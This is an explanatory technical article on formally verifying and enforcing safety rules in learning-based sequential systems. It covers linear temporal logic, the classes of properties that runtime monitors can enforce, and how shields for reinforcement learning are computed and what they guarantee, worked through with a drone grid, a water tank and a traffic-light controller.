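# Formal verification and runtime enforcement of safety constraints in learning-based sequential systems

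## What does it mean to verify or enforce a safety constraint on a learning system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For conventional software, the proof is about a program that people wrote. A learning-based system is harder to reason about because an algorithm has tuned its behaviour from data or trial and error. The result is often a neural network, a large array of numbers that engineers did not choose and cannot simply read. Some of these systems also act in sequence, taking in the result of each action before acting again. Examples include a warehouse robot, a car's steering controller, a program that plays Go and a language model that operates other software. An error in such a system may show its effects many steps after the choice that caused it.

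Engineers who need a learning system to respect a safety rule can try to prove before deployment that it will, or attach a monitor that reports violations. They can also use runtime enforcement, which places a component between the system and the world to block or replace forbidden actions. These approaches share a vocabulary, which a toy example is enough to introduce.

### A drone on fifteen cells

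For example, a delivery drone operates on a map five cells wide and three cells high, with cells numbered by column and row from the south-west corner. The depot is at (1,1), the customer is at (5,1), and a building fills (3,2). *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of one enforcement technique, works through a similar case. The drone's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moves north, south, east and west. In almost every cell, the drone moves in the direction it chooses, but in (2,1) a wind blows from the south. A drone that heads east from there reaches (3,1) with probability 0.9 and hits the building with probability 0.1.

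A model of this kind, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, is called a Markov decision process (MDP). Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that MDPs are convenient because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the model needs no record of how the drone got there. The policy is the rule that picks the next action. Here it could be a table with one entry for each of the 14 free cells; in larger systems it is usually a neural network. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions, such as (1,1), east, (2,1), east, crash. Because of the wind, one policy can produce many different traces.

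In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns the policy instead of a person writing it. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its policy to maximize the expected total reward. The drone might lose 1 point per move and gain 20 for a delivery. The agent starts with no information about which moves increase its reward, so it has to explore, trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

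Real models are much larger than this one, and most of their detail has nothing to do with safety. If the state also recorded which of the 14 free cells holds the customer and whether the parcel is still aboard, the model would have 14 × 14 × 2 = 392 states. Neither fact affects whether the drone hits a wall, so 14 positions and one crash state are enough to model collisions. A simplified model of the environment that keeps what matters for safety is called an abstraction. Goodall and colleagues leave the coins out of their abstraction of a Pac-Man-like maze game, where the rule is to avoid the ghost.

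An abstraction can also drop the probabilities and record only that a gust may come, but it must not leave out anything that can really happen. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore require abstractions to be conservative with respect to the real environment. If the model omits a real possibility, the guarantee may no longer hold, whereas including a possibility that doesn't exist in reality only restricts the drone's movement more than necessary.

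### Writing the rule down

A specification is a precise statement of which traces are allowed. The usual language for it is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Four of them carry most of the load:

- G, "always": at every step, the drone is outside the building.
- F, "eventually": at some step, the drone delivers the parcel.
- X, "next": if the battery warning is on now, the drone is descending one step later.
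- U, "until": the latch holds the parcel until the drone is over the customer's cell, and the drone does get there.

Operators combine. The battery rule should hold throughout the flight, so its full form is G(warning → X descending).

Safety and liveness requirements differ in whether a finite trace can violate them. If the drone hits the building at step two, it breaks the rule "always outside the building", and nothing that happens afterwards can undo that. The trace up to that point is a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed trace. A safety property is a requirement whose every violation contains a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, described the "bad thing" in such a property as irremediable and as happening at an identifiable point. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so every finite trace has some continuation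 that satisfies it. "Eventually delivers" is a liveness property because the parcel may still arrive at step 1,001 after a thousand idle steps.

The continuations in these definitions are all conceivable sequences of states, including ones no physical drone could produce. "Eventually delivers" is therefore a liveness property even for a wrecked drone that will never deliver anything, since the classification depends only on the requirement.

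An "until" requirement, such as keeping a parcel secure until delivery, is neither purely a safety property nor purely a liveness property. Opening the latch early produces a bad prefix, but a drone that hovers forever with its parcel secure violates the requirement without ever producing one. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Engineers can often replace an open-ended requirement with one that has a deadline. "Delivers within 30 moves" is a safety property because any violation is evident by the thirtieth move.

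Bad prefixes matter in practice because a finite automaton can recognise them. Goodall and colleagues explain that every formula in the safety fragment of LTL has such an automaton, which reads the trace step by step and enters a marked state exactly when a bad prefix has occurred. The automaton for the battery rule needs three states: no descent due, descent due, and rule broken. Its memory does not grow with the length of the flight. Pairing the automaton's state with the drone's state reduces any question about such a rule to whether the combined system can reach a marked state.

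### Proving, monitoring and enforcing

Verification before use covers every trace the system could produce. In model checking, its automatic form, a program determines whether all runs of a model satisfy a given property. For the policy "fly east along the bottom row", the checker finds the trace that ends in the building and rejects the policy. The detour along the top row takes eight moves instead of four, but it passes because none of its traces ends in a crash. The checker needs the policy, a model of the environment and the specification, and it gives a verdict before the first flight. That verdict applies only to the policy that was checked, so if training continues afterwards, the proof has to be done again. Checking also requires a lot of computation, because the number of states tends to grow very rapidly as a model gains detail.

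Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A monitor needs only the specification and a view of the trace, so it can watch a black-box system without a model. However, it checks only the run it observes. Leucker and Schallhart argue that two verdicts are too few, and use true, false and inconclusive. While the drone flies, a monitor for "always outside the building" can output only "inconclusive" or "false", because the drone might still crash at the next step. For "eventually delivers", it outputs "inconclusive" until the parcel arrives, and then "true".

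A monitor of this kind detects violations but does not respond to them. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that some researchers take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system, and that the field has not agreed on its terms. Leucker and Schallhart's narrower sense is more useful because it keeps detection separate from intervention. Detection is still valuable for a system already proved safe, because the proof concerns a model, and a monitor can check whether the real machine behaves as the model predicts.

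An enforcer must act before the bad prefix is complete, so it needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, which a monitor can do without. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the enforcer must brake long before anything abnormal is visible to keep the car from going over. The enforcer must also keep the system out of states that look harmless but from which failure is no longer avoidable, and it needs the model to identify them.

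An enforcement component does not need to know the policy. On the drone's map, a component for "never hit the building" removes five moves and allows all others. Four of them point straight into the building from the cells beside it: east from (2,2), west from (4,2), north from (3,1) and south from (3,3). The fifth is the move east from (2,1), which is usually harmless, but wind can push the drone into the building. Any policy that acts through this component is safe on this map, even one that has barely begun to learn. Engineers call such a component a shield when they compute it from a specification and a model, usually one with discrete states. Its permissiveness is how much safe behaviour it allows, which matters because a component that kept the drone grounded would enforce the rule perfectly but be useless.

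### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

An easier approach, which RL practitioners use constantly, is to subtract points for a crash and let the agent learn to avoid crashing. This does not guarantee safety during exploration, because the agent learns about the penalty by crashing.

An agent can still be unsafe after training, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose a crash ends the flight and subtracts P points, while each move still subtracts 1 point and a delivery earns 20. The detour always scores 20 − 8 = 12. The short route scores 20 − 4 = 16 with probability 0.9, and otherwise loses 2 points for the moves made and P for the crash, so its expected score is 14.2 − 0.1P. If P is below 22, the short route has the higher expected score, so an agent that has learned its task perfectly takes it and crashes on one delivery in ten.

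Raising P above 22 fixes this, but that threshold depends on how often the gust comes. If it comes once in a hundred passes instead of once in ten, the same calculation gives a threshold of 382. Rarer accidents require larger penalties to prevent them, so a designer cannot calculate the required penalty without knowing how likely the accident is.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows the same switch in a four-state example and derives a general threshold for tasks that end in either a goal or a failure. If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state must be lower than both R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D/C. D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, under any policy. C measures how strongly the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Below that threshold, the optimal policy minimizes the probability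 of failure, though failure may still be possible. Both D and C depend on the full set of policies, so calculating them requires the knowledge of the environment that a penalty had seemed to make unnecessary. The method in *ROSARL* instead estimates the penalty during training, and where outcomes are random, the estimate grows as the agent enters unsafe states.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) proves that, for deterministic systems, some finite penalty for violating constraints makes the optimal controller safe wherever safety is still possible, and that any larger penalty does too. It also cites a benchmark in which penalty methods beat an algorithm designed for constraints. But the minimum penalty is often impossible to compute, and the theorem applies to exactly optimal controllers, without accounting for the approximation errors of learned ones. Simply choosing a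 very large penalty causes other problems. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that overlarge penalties slow learning, and *CSPO* (2026) notes that large coefficients can make training noisier and the resulting behaviour overcautious.

A learned policy can be far from optimal when accidents are rare. If each pass through the gap has a 1 per cent chance of a gust, the chance of flying it a hundred times without a crash is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An agent with that history has no evidence that the gap is dangerous, however large the penalty for crashing. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, notes that a learned policy carries no guarantee against violations, especially in situations unlike its training. It therefore uses the learned policy to guide a controller that imposes the constraints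 explicitly.

Constrained RL limits the expected amount of violation instead of setting a fixed penalty for it, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the original wind, a drone could meet a limit of five crashes per hundred deliveries by tossing a coin to choose between the short route and the detour. It would meet the limit on average but could still hit the wall on any single flight. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats requirements that must hold at every step as a stricter class, which engineers often enforce with an external mechanism. For heating and cooling control, *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares a fixed penalty, an automatically adjusted penalty, and a method that corrects each action before it takes effect. Only the correcting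 method uses a model to enforce the requirement.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee for a learning system is conditional on that model. It has the form "if the model covers what the environment can do, and the specification captures what people meant, then no trace violates the rule, or the probability of a violation is at most some small number ε." The strength of the conclusion depends on the premises. For shields, Goodall and colleagues match the type of model to the guarantee it can support. A conservative abstraction supports a worst-case guarantee, and known transition probabilities support a numerical bound on risk. A model learned from data supports only a statement with a stated level of confidence, or one calibrated against experience. Either premise can be false even when the proof is valid. The drone with its five forbidden moves will never hit the building at (3,2) on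 the map, but it could still fly into a crane that was put up last week and isn't on the map.

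## Which requirements can be enforced at runtime at all?

The drone's enforcement component worked because it had a map and a model of the wind, which a simpler monitor lacks. A simpler monitor receives each action just before the program carries it out, has no information about later actions, and can respond only by halting the program. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The theorem doesn't depend on how the program chooses its actions, so it also holds for neural networks.

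### Three conditions on a monitor that can only halt

Schneider defines a requirement broadly, as any condition on the whole set of executions a program can produce. He calls this a "security policy", which is unrelated to a policy in reinforcement learning. He then derives three conditions that a requirement must meet for a halting monitor to enforce it.

A requirement can be enforced at runtime only if it can be checked on each execution separately. A monitor observes only the current execution, so it cannot compare that execution with others. Formally, a requirement P on a set Π of executions must reduce to a test P̂ on single executions, where P(Π) holds exactly when P̂(σ) holds for every σ in Π.

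The test must also be closed under prefixes, which means that if it rejects a finite execution, it rejects every extension of it. In a customer-service program, the rule "every refund is followed by a confirmation" fails this condition, because a run that stops right after a refund breaks the rule, while "refund, confirmation" satisfies it. When the refund comes up, the monitor cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. To be certain of preventing a violation, it has to halt the program before the refund, which also blocks the compliant run.

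Finally, the test must reject any bad execution after finitely many steps, because a monitor can only intervene at a finite step. The requirement "the program retries only finitely often" does not meet this condition. Only an execution that retries forever violates the requirement, so there is no particular retry at which the monitor should halt the program.

A requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property, and the finite executions that P̂ rejects are its bad prefixes. Schneider enforces such requirements with what he calls a security automaton, which has a transition for every permitted action. If a program attempts an action for which the current state has no transition, the monitor halts the program.

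His smallest example is a two-state automaton that prevents a program from sending messages after it has read a file. In the starting state, "no file read", the automaton permits every action. A FileRead moves it to the state "file read", where it permits everything except Send. In the trace Send, FileRead, FileRead, Send, the first Send leaves the state unchanged, the first FileRead moves the automaton to "file read", and the second keeps it there. The last Send has no transition, so the monitor halts the program before it sends the message. The monitor needs only one bit of memory to allow the first Send and block the last.

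The automaton is reliable only if its definition of Send includes every way a program can send a message. Schneider warns that there may be many, some of them hard to find.

### Secrets and waiting times

The file rule stands in for the requirement that the program not leak secrets, which a monitor cannot enforce directly. Suppose a program reads a secret bit, which happens to be 1, and then prints 1. It may be copying the secret, or it may print 1 whatever the secret is, in which case it reveals nothing. The trace is identical in both cases, and only a run with the secret set to 0 would distinguish them. Information flow is a relation between executions, so it fails the first condition.

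Halting a program can even create a leak. A program that prints a random bit reveals nothing about the secret bit, but if a monitor halted every run in which the two bits differed, each remaining output would equal the secret. Designers therefore use a stricter rule that a monitor can check on a single trace, such as "no Send after FileRead", even though it also blocks harmless messages.

A monitor cannot enforce "no user is denied the printer forever" by halting the program. This is a liveness property, because however long a user has waited, access could still come at the next step. Adding a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property, as a deadline did for the drone's delivery. A monitor can enforce "no user waits more than 100 steps" by halting the program at step 100, which satisfies the rule even though the user still doesn't get the printer.

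If the limit is 100 seconds instead, the rule is still a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Schneider proves that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, and he uses this case to show that it cannot enforce all of them.

### Monitors that edit the trace

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, describe a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. They require the monitor to be sound, so that whatever reaches the outside world satisfies the requirement, and transparent, so that runs that already comply keep their behaviour. Without transparency, a monitor that suppressed every action would be acceptable for most requirements.

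An edit automaton can enforce the refund rule. When the program issues a refund, the automaton holds it back and lets the program continue as if the refund had gone through. When the program sends the confirmation, the automaton releases both in order. If no confirmation ever comes, the automaton never releases the refund, so the output trace still complies. The refund rule is a liveness property, since adding a confirmation can make any finite trace comply, so no halting monitor can enforce it.

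The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, and at each compliant prefix the automaton can release what it has held. They proved that edit automata can enforce every such property if the empty trace complies and a computer can decide whether any given finite trace complies. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

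A requirement that each refund have its own confirmation falls outside the class. Suppose the program produces refund 1, refund 2, confirmation 1, refund 3, confirmation 2, and so on without end. Every refund is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can release anything. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern in a program that opens and closes files or other resources.

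A more practical limit is that the monitor must simulate the results of the actions it holds back, which it cannot always do. For example, it cannot pretend to send an email and then supply the reply. If the confirmation must quote the bank's reference number, the program cannot write it until the real refund has gone through. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves the corresponding result for language models that make irreversible tool calls. A gate that allows or blocks each call before it happens cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot reverse a payment, and blocking one would disrupt a run that would have complied. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) also notes that enforcing some properties is possible in theory but would need an infeasible amount of memory.

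### Actions a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) returns to the halting monitor and distinguishes controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a component failure.

Two of their rules show that not every safety property is enforceable. The first, which is enforceable, forbids a login for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can count the ticks and refuse logins until enough have passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the trace still complies. The fourth tick violates the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing.

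This distinction gives an exact boundary where Schneider had only a necessary condition. Basin and colleagues proved that a halting monitor can enforce a requirement if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Every violating trace has a prefix that ends before any uncontrollable action can complete the violation, and that no possible continuation can repair.
- A computer can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of an allowed one.
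- The empty trace is allowed.

For a requirement in LTL, a program can check these conditions before anyone builds the monitor. Deciding whether they hold is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) combined this idea with editing. It classifies each action by whether the monitor can block it and whether the monitor can insert it. The clock tick example below comes from Basin and colleagues, and the others come from Khoury and Hallé.

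| | Monitor can block it | Monitor cannot block it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor can insert it** | opening a file | an added delay |
| **Monitor cannot insert it** | sending an email | a clock tick |

Every action falls in the bottom-left cell in Schneider's model and in the top-left cell in the edit automaton model. Real systems have actions in all four cells, so whether a rule is enforceable depends on the system as well as the rule.

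### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor that cannot enforce the refund rule can still report on it. But if its only verdicts are true, false and inconclusive, it will output "inconclusive" for as long as the program runs, whether or not a customer is waiting. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore split "inconclusive" in two, giving four verdicts.

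*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) defines the four verdicts for runs that eventually end. The monitor first checks whether the trace would comply if the run stopped now. If it would, the requirement is permanently satisfied when every continuation also complies, and currently satisfied when some continuation would not. If it would not, the requirement is permanently violated when no continuation complies, and currently violated when at least one does. The table applies these definitions to the refund rule, with and without a deadline.

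| Trace so far | Every refund is followed by a confirmation | The same, within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| refund | currently violated | currently violated |
| refund, lookup | currently violated | currently violated |
| refund, lookup, lookup | currently violated | permanently violated |
| refund, lookup, lookup, confirmation | currently satisfied | permanently violated |

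Without a deadline, the verdict can switch back and forth until the run ends, when it becomes final. Halting the program while a refund is unconfirmed would therefore make a repairable violation permanent. By contrast, the requirement "at least one confirmation is sent" is permanently satisfied after the first confirmation.

Deadlines make verdicts more useful. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether an instruction receives a readback, the spoken repetition that confirms it. The monitor reports a missing readback as "not-yet-violated" for the first 30 time units and as a violation after that.

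Monitoring several rules together can reveal a violation sooner than monitoring each one separately. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who pays must later collect a ticket, and nobody may both collect a ticket and cancel. If a customer pays and then cancels, neither rule is permanently violated on its own, since collecting the ticket would satisfy the first and never collecting it would satisfy the second. A monitor for the two rules combined reports a permanent violation at the cancellation, because no continuation satisfies both.

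### Acting early enough

Whether a trace can still satisfy a requirement depends on which continuations count. If every conceivable continuation counts, Alshiekh and colleagues' car heading for a cliff is compliant right up to the edge, because it could still stop instantly. Basin and colleagues instead define enforceability relative to a "trace universe", the set of sequences that can actually occur. This set is the model of the environment that an enforcer needs. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, the enforcer has to block the action that would take it closer than that at full speed, because that action completes the bad prefix.

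A model of the system can also allow a monitor to confirm that a requirement is met. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system that produces either a signal r or an error, then never produces either again. A monitor with this model outputs "true" for "no error ever occurs" as soon as r appears, whereas a monitor without it can never output "true".

Physical systems also need a model because halting may not be an option. Schneider found that a monitor that can either halt the program or let it substitute another action can enforce no more requirements than one that can only halt it. A monitor that must always let the program continue can enforce fewer, because for some requirements every available next action may be a violation. A drone in flight has this problem because switching off its motors does not hold it in place. Its enforcement component must ensure that every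 action it permits leaves a safe action available afterwards, whatever the wind does. Engineers calculate which actions to permit by solving a safety game between the system and its environment.

Even with a correct model, the component may have to give up transparency. On the drone's map, a flight east from (2,1) that meets no gust is compliant, so a transparent monitor would have to permit the move. A gust, which no monitor can block, could then push the drone into the building. By Basin and colleagues' definition, "never hit the building" is therefore not enforceable on this map. The component that removes the eastward move enforces a stronger rule, which also prevents some harmless flights.

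## How is a shield computed, and what does it guarantee?

A person can find the five forbidden moves on the drone's map by inspection, but a larger model needs an algorithm. The standard algorithm treats the system and its environment as opponents in a game. For every state, it computes which actions leave the system able to avoid a violation whatever the environment does next. The finished shield is essentially a lookup table of those actions.

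### From traffic lights to learning agents

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for computer hardware, where designs are often too complex to verify in full. One example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use car sensors, timers and signals from neighbouring lights, but the safety rules are short. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without a red phase in between.

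The researchers computed a shield from these rules alone, so it works with any controller. They tested it on a controller with a planted bug that, in rare circumstances, switched green straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step and then let the controller's output through again. A circuit has to output something at every step, so this shield could not halt the system, as Schneider's monitor does, or hold outputs back, as an edit automaton does.

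Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the technique to reinforcement learning. The traffic-light rules constrain the controller's own outputs, but the rules for a learning agent often concern something the agent affects only indirectly, such as its distance from a wall. The shield therefore also needs an abstraction of the environment.

### The water tank as a game

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, an agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. The agent has to learn how to save energy, because the heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance. The flow ranges, however, are known. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and falls by 0 to 1 while it is closed.

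The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. In LTL, the specification has four parts:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The construction first turns this specification into an automaton. To apply the three-second rule, the automaton must track the current setting and whether it has lasted one, two, or at least three seconds, which takes six states. Changing the setting too early leads to an error state. So does a level below 1 litre or above 99 litres, which leaves a one-litre margin at each end.

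The abstraction divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre and records which bands can follow which under each valve setting. It contains no probabilities and nothing about the heater.

Pairing each automaton state with each band gives 6 × 100 = 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one error state and add a "paradise state" for any behaviour the abstraction rules out, such as a level that jumps by 10 litres in a second. The resulting game has 602 states.

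The system player chooses the valve setting, and the environment player chooses how the level changes within the stated limits. The system player wins if the play never reaches the error state. It also wins if the play reaches the paradise state, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

### Working backwards from failure

To solve the game, the algorithm grows a set of dangerous states, starting with the error state. In each round, it adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set, whatever the system does. In symbols, with D₀ containing only the error state:

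Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a, some response of the environment leads from s into Dᵢ}

The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many states. The remaining states form the winning region, W, from which the system can avoid failure forever. The shield permits an action only if every possible response of the environment leads to a state in W.

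Three states of the tank show how this works:

- **Closed for two seconds, level between 1 and 2 litres.** The valve must stay closed for another second, and the level may drop below 1 litre. The algorithm adds this state in the first round.
- **Closed for one second, level between 2 and 3 litres.** The valve must again stay closed, and the level may drop by a litre, which leads to the state above. The algorithm adds this state in the second round.
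- **Open for at least three seconds, level between 3 and 4 litres.** Closing the valve may lead to the state above, but leaving it open cannot lower the level. This state is therefore not dangerous, and the shield only removes the option of closing the valve.

Closing the valve is safe only at 4 litres or more, because it then has to stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres (4 − 3 × 1 = 1). Opening it is safe only at 93 litres or less, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres (93 + 3 × 2 = 99). Alshiekh and colleagues report both limits. A similar calculation, with one second instead of three, gives the levels at which the agent may leave the valve as it is.

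| Valve has been | Keep the setting | Change the setting |
|---|---|---|
| closed for at least 3 seconds | at 2 litres or more | at 93 litres or less |
| open for at least 3 seconds | at 97 litres or less | at 4 litres or more |
| in its current setting for less than 3 seconds | required | forbidden |

Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent can choose freely once the three seconds are up, so it still makes nearly all the decisions about energy. An enforcer that waited for the level to reach 99 litres could act too late, because a valve that had opened only a second earlier would have to stay open for two more.

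For some specifications, no shield exists. If each valve setting had to last a minute, opening the valve could add 120 litres, while leaving it closed would eventually let the tank run dry. The set of dangerous states would grow until it included every combination of valve state and level. In such cases, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to relax the safety requirements if they can.

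### The cost of solving the game

The time needed to compute a shield is proportional to the size of the game, counting both states and transitions. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second. The game grows quickly when a system has several interacting parts, because their numbers of states multiply. Ten such tanks on a shared water supply would have 600¹⁰ combinations of states, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Ramadge and Wonham described this exponential growth in the 1980s in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, and noted that splitting a problem into modules can reduce it. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

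Complicated rules also make a shield take longer to compute. Bloem and colleagues tried nine combinations of rules for a bus arbiter, the part of a chip that decides which component may use a shared connection. Three combinations were still unsolved after an hour, although none of the nine needed an automaton with more than 23 states. Their method takes more computation than the one for the tank because, after each correction, the shield keeps track of every output the faulty design might have been meant to produce.

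Deadlines can also make a shield slow to compute, because the automaton has to count the steps. For one rule, extending the deadline from 12 steps to 16 increased the computing time from 5.4 to 377 seconds. Bloem and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, since the critical rules of a system are usually few and simple.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces only unsafe actions. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. A pre-shield offers only "close". If the agent chooses "open", a post-shield sends "close" to the valve instead.

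Pre-shields and post-shields use the same winning region. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-shield by selecting one action from the pre-shield's list, preferably the agent's choice if it is on the list.

A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a restricted list of actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any policy, including one that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

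However, a post-shield makes it unclear what the agent should learn from an action that never took effect. In the example, the agent chose "open", but the reward it received came from keeping the valve closed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to handle this:

- The agent records a penalty for "open". It then learns that the action is unsafe at this level without ever having caused an overflow.
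- The agent credits "open" with the reward that "close" earned. It then has no reason to stop choosing "open", which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it.

In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, even if a penalty makes this less likely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action the shield actually carried out. Könighofer (2023), in *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, also describes penalizing the actions a pre-shield removes from the list.

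When there are more than two actions, a post-shield also needs a way to pick the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The shield picks an action the agent did not list only if every action in the ranking is unsafe.

The terms are not entirely standard. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses "post-shield" for a shield added only after training. In that paper, agents trained with the shield did better than agents given it afterward, because the latter had sometimes learned strategies that the shield then had to override.

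### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems about shields built this way. The correctness theorem applies when the system starts in the winning region and the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. Every trace the agent, shield and environment can jointly produce then satisfies the specification, and the shield always leaves at least one action available.

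The proof is by induction. Every state in W has at least one action that keeps the play in W however the environment responds, and the shield permits only such actions. A play that starts in W therefore never leaves it, whatever the agent's policy, and so never reaches the error state, which is outside W.

This theorem does not guarantee safety once the shield enters the paradise state. If a burst pipe added 10 litres in a second, the shield would enter that state and permit every action from then on. The system would have won the game, but the real tank might be about to overflow. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a predefined fallback, such as braking or landing, for a system that ends up outside the winning region.

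The minimal interference theorem states that the shield removes an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action could lead to a violation that no later choice by the agent could rule out.

To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such an environment by assigning positive probability to every response the abstraction allows. The shield removes an action only if the environment player could then force a violation. Because the specification is a safety property, that violation takes finitely many steps, so it can occur with positive probability in the constructed environment. The abstraction fits both this environment and the real one, so a shield computed from the abstraction alone could not safely permit the action.

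Minimal interference is weaker than Ligatti and colleagues' transparency requirement, because a minimally interfering shield such as the drone's still prevents some harmless flights. When an application can tolerate some risk, engineers instead build shields that limit the probability of a violation.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on how precise the abstraction is. If the tank's outflow never exceeded half a litre per second, closing the valve would be safe at 2.5 litres. A shield built on the original figures would still require 4 litres, yet it would be minimally interfering as the theorem defines it. A more permissive shield therefore needs a more precise abstraction, which usually means a larger game.

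### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any MDP, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this guarantee still holds when a shield changes the effects of the agent's actions, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. Each state of this combined MDP pairs a state of the environment with a state of the shield. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions from it, while a post-shield keeps them but gives them the effects of their replacements.

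The argument holds only if the shield stays fixed during learning. The shield may choose replacement actions at random, but the probabilities must not change over time, or the combined system would no longer be a single MDP.

The agent must also be able to observe the shield's state. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is closed. The shield will allow the action "open" if the valve closed five seconds ago, but will replace that action if the valve closed one second ago. An agent that saw only the level and the valve setting could not distinguish these cases. For a rule such as "never hit the building", the shield needs no memory of its own, so observing the drone's position is enough.

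The policy the agent converges to is the best one the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. A shielded drone will learn the detour even if the crash penalty is so small that the short route earns more reward. The argument also doesn't guarantee convergence for an algorithm that had no such guarantee without the shield. Experiments are needed to measure how shields affect the speed of learning.

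### Keeping a goal within reach

The same approach appeared in control engineering long before shields. In supervisory control, a supervisor watches the events in a factory or machine and disables some of them. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a coffee machine whose supervisor can disable grinding, brewing and pouring but can't stop a customer from pressing the button. Basin and colleagues draw the same distinction for monitors, between events they can disable and events they can't.

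In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham showed that deciding whether a supervisor exists reduces to finding the largest controllable set of legal event sequences. A set is controllable if no event beyond the supervisor's control can lead out of it. For safety rules, this largest set plays the same role as the winning region.

Supervisory control also requires the supervisor to be non-blocking, which the tank's shield need not be. Non-blocking means that every run can still be extended to a completed task. The coffee machine has two recipes, one with one grinding step and two brewing steps, and another with two grinding steps and three brewing steps. A third grinding step would be harmless, but it fits neither recipe, so the machine could never finish the cup. The supervisor therefore disables grinding after the second grinding step.

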